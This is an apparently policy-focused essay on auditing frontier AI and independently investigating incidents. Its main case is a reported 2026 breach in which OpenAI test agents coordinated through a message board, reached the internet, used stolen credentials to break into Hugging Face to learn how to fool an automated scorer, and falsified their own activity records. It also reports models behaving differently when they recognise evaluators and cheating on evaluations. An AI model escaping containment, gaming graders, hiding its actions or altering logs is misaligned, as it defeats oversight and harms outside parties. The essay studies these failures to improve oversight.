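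An accounting firm cannot choose the criteria it audits against, because FASB decides how its client must report a three-year subscription. A PCAOB for AI could discipline an auditor that lost its transcripts or hid a payment from a developer. But it would have no clear basis for disciplining an auditor that tested a model honestly and accepted a 10% attack rate, unless another body had set a limit below 10%. The proposal would therefore leave FASB's role unfilled.

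### Whether auditors can keep up

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered outside evaluators access comparable to that of his company's own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could still redact sensitive material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The experts Krywko (2026) interviewed for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* were not reassured.

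Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argued that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. But he warned that auditors who work beside a company's staff become their friends and find it harder to criticise them. An overseer would therefore need to require interviews while limiting how long each auditor stays at one developer. Chiodo also thinks an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team, which would be difficult when developers can pay the same experts more.

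In August, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI companies. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, while newer models' reasoning no longer does. An auditing standard could require auditors to run the same tests under several identities and report any difference. That would catch this problem, though not every way a model might recognise a test.

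Chiodo would sample the model's behaviour without giving it any sign that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that sampling ordinary conversations doesn't let auditors anticipate new dangers. Both are probably right, since sampling can show whether a test was realistic but can't replace a search for failures that haven't happened yet.

Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose reviewing slow-changing matters, such as management and security, once or twice a year. A new model or serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor the deployed system for changes. A certificate would list the conditions on which it depended and would lapse or drop to a lower level when one changed. For example, a certificate for a model without internet access would stop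 covering that model on the day the developer connected it.

This is a good remedy for outdated conclusions, but it can't fix an inadequate test. Five months after the paper came out, METR could not get a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often, and measuring it more often with the same tasks would not have helped. At present, auditors can probably keep up with a developer's management and record-keeping better than with its newest model's capabilities.

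### Box-ticking and the reply to it

Critics of fixed standards fear that companies will learn to satisfy the standard without becoming safer. Enron's partnerships, designed around a rule requiring 3% outside equity, are an example. AI developers can also train a model on the test. Standards take years to revise, while models change within months. But if auditors can decide everything themselves, developers will look for the most lenient auditor.

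Brundage and colleagues reply that the methods should change while the goals stay the same. They point to the PCAOB's general standard, which states what an audit must achieve and leaves much of the method to the auditor's professional judgement. They would also keep some tests secret from developers and have auditors search freely for new weaknesses in addition to following the standard procedure.

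The reply is more persuasive about methods than about verdicts. The instruction to "obtain sufficient evidence that the model stays within its scope" will not go out of date, but two auditors could easily disagree about what is sufficient. A workable compromise would keep whatever decides the verdict constant while regularly changing anything a developer could rehearse. For instance, the limit could stay at 3% for two years while auditors replaced the 300 scenarios every quarter. The overseer would have to check that the new scenarios were about as difficult as the old ones, or a developer could fail one quarter and pass the next without changing its model.

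### A narrower body that asks who can say no

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) avoids the problem of setting safety limits by focusing on people. It proposes that every developer publicly answer three questions: who inside the organisation can stop a system and who answers for approving it; who outside checks the decision and what they can do if they disagree; and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

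A satisfactory answer must name the decision-maker, give the date the arrangement took effect, and include a number others can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also describe a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that nobody has done either. "Our safety committee reviews every launch" would fail. "Maria Lindqvist has been able to halt any training run since 1 March; staff challenged six of 40 decisions, two changed, and an outside observer watched us test the stop in May" would pass if the records supported it.

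The first step is for a developer to publish its answers, which it can do alone and without slowing down. Later, contracts would give an outside supervisor the power to stop a system, and eventually law would make the arrangements binding. Rosenbacke and colleagues compared fifty older safeguards and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. The independent body they propose would judge only the answers about who holds control. A pooled levy would fund it, and it would dissolve if nobody took part.

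These criteria are easier to audit than most safety limits. Two auditors with the same records should agree on whether Lindqvist had the authority and whether the test took place. Auditors could also see when checking has fallen behind, because developers would publish how long they take to build and check each system. If a company finished a new version every 30 days but its only checking team needed 45 days for each, the team would check about eight of the year's twelve versions.

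But the body would not decide what Lindqvist should refuse to release. A developer could name her, record every objection and still let her approve a model that attacked outsiders in 10% of runs. The public would then know whom to blame, and she would have a personal reason to be careful, which is worth having while nobody has agreed on a limit. The provision for dissolving the body would keep it from surviving as a formality, but would also let developers get rid of it by staying away.

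## Independent investigation of incidents: the Hugging Face breach

An inspector can catch a careless audit before it does harm. After a serious incident, someone also has to establish what happened and whether the developer, the testers or the criteria were at fault. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Two reports on the breach came out that August. OpenAI wrote one and set many of the terms for the outsiders who wrote the other.

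### From a test to a break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. As is usual in such tests, it had switched off safeguards it uses in its public products. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the permitted way, though they did not intend this.

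Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for each other in an internal system that supplied them with software, and they used weaknesses in that system to reach the internet. There they found other people's login credentials, which helped them break into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

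Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later.

### The terms of the outside inquiry

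OpenAI ran its own investigation of the breach and engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate its key findings. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to study how the agents behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood did the study and wrote a joint report.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, its planned remedies and how training had produced the behaviour.

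The outsiders were going to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They began with about 80 transcripts of agents' activity and soon received about 200 more, but wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back twice. During the second visit, they traced a sample of messages to the agents that had written them and found that most of the relevant activity was missing from their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the analysis and estimated that they had roughly 30% of it. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them a much fuller set of about 1,300 transcripts, which covered a little over 90% of the activity on the main message board. They learned only then that some agents had falsified parts of their own activity records, in small experiments that affected about 7% of the transcripts.

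OpenAI deserves credit for those invitations, but it could have declined to issue them. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request data. They also could not question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

METR took no fee, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that it is funded by donations. But it used about $400,000 in free OpenAI credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts that were too numerous for three people to get through. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. Greenblatt called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", according to The Next Web. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk called the model's analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents'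 reasoning often swayed it. The investigators also could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the joint report, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR and Redwood had one useful safeguard, a first-page statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important to the conclusions without noting it in the text. According to the statement, OpenAI had not.

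OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and Wijk and colleagues changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. They also disclose that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and in negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would not have had to consider that risk.

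### Where the two reports agree and differ

Both reports attribute most of the attack to the unreleased research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a smaller role, and both describe agents that coordinated through the message board. They differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI's report said they expected to find solutions and other relevant material there. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer.

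The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, the AI analysis classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The difference between these motives would matter to anyone writing a criterion. Requiring developers to keep test answers off the internet would address only the search for solutions. Letting an agent report that a task is impossible, without counting that report as a failure, might remove both motives.

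The reports also cover different periods. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) goes back to the spring and describes several missed warnings. By 26 May an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the shared software system crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff rebuilt the system with tighter restrictions and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

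OpenAI admits that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. That may well be true, but the outside investigators had no mandate to ask who knew what, or why the company thought it was safe to restart. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, although the report drew on their work.

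Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it had given the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and that Hugging Face's own account of the attack, which came out in July, gives outsiders far more technical evidence to check than OpenAI's does.

### Which findings anyone had to act on

OpenAI turned some of the findings into internal rules. It is extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to more of its tests and training. If staff receive a serious alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are now expected to pause the activity. An auditor could check whether staff follow this rule with a log of alerts and pauses. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but nobody outside the company has publicly tested that claim.

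The 30-minute rule is close to an auditable criterion, but OpenAI wrote it and can change it. The only reviewers OpenAI names for its remedies are an internal group of safety leaders and a committee of its foundation's board. If OpenAI put the rule into the safety framework that California law makes it publish and follow, the state could hold the company to it, but other developers could still choose to wait longer.

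Nobody had to respond to several other findings. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to warn a human about the attack and only three to six that considered it, some of which saw no way to do it. A criterion could require developers to give every agent a channel for reporting problems, but no American agency has to consider this idea or explain a decision to reject it. Nobody has to decide whether a hacking test may include impossible tasks, either.

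The breach helped persuade Anthropic and OpenAI to promise outside evaluators inside access. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first outside evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that some evaluators have argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

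Some authorities can compel OpenAI to answer questions. The European Commission sent it questions in November, and California's attorney general has subpoenaed it, according to the opinion post *Profitable Panic*. But both are enforcers, so OpenAI's lawyers have good reason to volunteer as little as possible.

### How the NTSB investigates

American aviation has an accident investigator separate from its regulator. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 within the new Department of Transportation, which also contains the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that certifies aircraft and writes the rules for flying. In 1974 Congress passed a law that removed the board from the department, reasoning that an accident may reveal faults in the department's own rules and that an investigator inside the department can't deal with those properly.

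The president appoints the board's five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may come from one party. As with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the law lets him remove them only for specified causes. President Trump nevertheless dismissed the vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, so separation from the department has not fully protected the board from the White House.

The board determines the "probable cause" of an accident, not who is legally to blame. It cannot fine anyone. People who sue for damages can use its staff's factual findings as evidence, but the law bars them from using the board's reports. A manufacturer's engineer who admits a design error to the board may still face a lawsuit, but the board's conclusion will not decide the case.

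Investigators need the manufacturer's knowledge, so the board makes companies "parties" to an inquiry. After a crash, Boeing might supply engineers who know how a part should have worked. Parties may propose findings, but they do not take part in the board's analysis or write its report, and they may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them. A 1999 study by the research organisation RAND warned that parties still have a conflict of interest, because they expect lawsuits and can steer investigators towards other causes.

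The board can punish a party that publicises its own version of events. In June 2024 Boeing discussed the possible cause of a mid-air accident with journalists before the inquiry had finished, and the board cut off Boeing's access to the investigation's information. OpenAI presented its own account of the breach at a security conference on 5 August 2026, the day METR and Redwood began their second visit.

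The transport secretary must reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation the board addresses to him. He must say whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all, and give a timetable for anything it adopts and reasons for anything it refuses. The replies are public. Companies that receive recommendations are not required to reply.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB after an air crash |
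|---|---|---|
| Who decides to investigate | OpenAI | The board |
| Who sets the scope | OpenAI chose the dates; both sides agreed the questions | The board |
| How investigators get evidence | OpenAI supplies it voluntarily | Control of the wreckage, subpoenas, help from parties |
| Who pays | METR's donors, plus credits from OpenAI | Congress |
| Who controls publication | The authors, subject to OpenAI's redactions | The board, within secrecy laws |
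| Who must answer | No one | The transport secretary, for recommendations to the department |

### A recommendation that has waited since 2008

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found a year later that FAA decisions had caused the accident. The FAA had let helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards to separate them from airliners, and had failed to act on recommendations to move the helicopters (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

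The department acted quickly on one recommendation. In March 2025 the board urged the FAA to close part of a helicopter route while planes were using certain runways. The FAA closed that stretch permanently within days.

The board has also recommended since 2008 that aircraft carry ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions of other aircraft nearby. In 2010 the FAA required aircraft in busy airspace to broadcast their positions by 2020, but did not require them to receive other aircraft's broadcasts. ADS-B In was still not compulsory when the two aircraft collided, 17 years after the board first recommended it.

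In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to require the equipment. The following February it fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House. House leaders had a rival bill, which at that stage directed the FAA to draft a rule and exempted some business jets and small planes. They said their bill addressed the NTSB's 50 recommendations, but the board published a comparison to show that it did not, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026). The House passed a version of its bill in April by 396 votes to 10, but the two chambers were still deadlocked in late July. That month the FAA's head said the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers.

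The duty to reply therefore requires an explanation but does not require a rule. The FAA could close a stretch of helicopter route on its own authority and at little cost to airlines, whereas ADS-B In requires new equipment on many aircraft, and some owners object to paying for it. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told senators that she would support a law making the collision recommendations compulsory (Roll Call, *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash*, 2026).

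### Why investigators should not write the criteria

If the FAA had investigated the Washington collision, it would have had to blame its own helicopter routes. An investigator that wrote criteria would eventually face the same problem. Suppose an AI investigation board had examined the compromise of 5 July and ruled that hacking tests could resume once OpenAI had rebuilt the shared system and tightened access to it. OpenAI did both, and agents got out again within about a day of the restart. The board would then have had to tell the public that its own criterion had failed. The EU's AI Office has the same conflict of interest over its Code.

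Separating investigation from rulemaking also lets investigators recommend stronger remedies, just as NIOSH could recommend exposure limits without having to show that employers could afford them. Investigators who also had to write the rule might leave out a remedy because they knew it would be hard to defend.

Separating investigation from rulemaking causes delay, and sometimes people die in accidents that a refused recommendation would have prevented. A body that did both could move from a finding to a rule faster, as the EU's AI Office might. But investigators can press for a rule without writing it. When the House presented its bill as an answer to the NTSB's findings, the board could say publicly that the bill fell short. Pressing for rules still carries some risk, because an investigator that has campaigned for a particular remedy may be slow to notice if it later fails. That seems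 less dangerous than having no one independent to judge whether a rule answers the findings.

For frontier AI, a duty to reply would need to cover developers as well as officials. The FAA can change a flight path itself, but no American agency writes binding safety rules for AI tests, so many recommendations would go to the companies. A developer could have 30 days to say whether it would adopt a recommendation, such as giving its agents a way to report problems, and would have to publish its reasons if it refused. A future regulator could use a poor answer as the starting point for a criterion.

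### Sending investigators into AI companies

In 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a computer security board modeled on the NTSB. It had no power to compel evidence, but in 2024 it published a severe report on how Chinese hackers had broken into Microsoft's email service. No statute required the board to exist, so the Trump administration was able to stop its work in January 2025 by dismissing its members, who were then investigating Chinese attacks on telephone companies.

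Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, introduced in September 2026, would create a board by statute. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* says the president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them. The board would have no regulatory power, but it could issue subpoenas and examine failures of official oversight, and it would have to publish its findings and recommendations. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* mentions no duty to respond to the recommendations. In November, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a proposal for a review board with support from both parties.

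Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants the government to send organisations such as METR, instead of officials, to investigate incidents. He argues that the government lacks the experts, that developers' safety staff would talk more freely to people they know, and that putting officials inside private companies would give the state too much power. Until Congress acts, he would have the White House telephone a developer and tell it to admit the investigators.

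This would be quick, but Leicht admits that it is far from ideal. The White House could also keep investigators out, and nothing would oblige anyone to publish the result. The private evaluators may also have already tested the model involved. METR, for example, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, a month before the breach. The model's small part in the attack limited the conflict of interest, but after another incident an evaluator might have to investigate whether it had missed a warning itself. Building up several such organisations, as Leicht advises, would help because one could investigate incidents involving models that another had tested.

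An investigator would need to be told about incidents. Representative Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express that he could not know whether the Hugging Face breach was unprecedented, because reporting was still voluntary. California and the EU already require reports of some serious incidents, but there is no general federal duty to report. An investigator also could not take every case. OpenAI and Anthropic are reviewing tens of thousands of incidents, many of them from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. A statute could require a full inquiry whenever an agent enters an outsider's system without permission, and let the investigator choose which other incidents to examine.

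Markey's bill would add a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses. Aviation has had a confidential one since 1976. NASA runs it because pilots trust NASA more than the agency that can suspend their licences. Anonymity is harder to preserve with only about five frontier developers, since anyone in the field could tell where a report about hundreds of cooperating agents came from. Legal protection for the person who reports would be more dependable than anonymity.

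The METR inquiry shows which powers a future investigator would need. The investigator should be able to choose its own questions and dates, interview staff, and order a developer to preserve logs, prompts and the exact model involved. It should also be able to run that model in a secure setting, which METR could not do, and have its own computing budget. Ten inquiries of this size a year would use about $4 million of credits, which is a lot for a body as small as CAISI but little for Congress. Investigators could analyse transcripts with another developer's model to avoid relying on a suspect one, and run it on government computers so that no competitor received OpenAI's secrets.

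Secrecy is harder to settle, because companies have some information that outsiders should not publish. In November METR reported on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, and the company removed many details. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help others speed up dangerous research. He may be right about some of the details, but his company profits from keeping them secret, so someone else should decide which ones to publish.

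Governments also withhold information, as Australia did with the full report of its Rapid Review. The NTSB's rules offer a better model. The board may publish a trade secret to protect health and safety, normally after giving the owner a chance to object. It cannot release cockpit voice recordings, but it publishes a transcript of the parts it considers relevant. An investigator of AI incidents could similarly keep the full record of agents' reasoning confidential and publish as many passages as it needs to support its findings.
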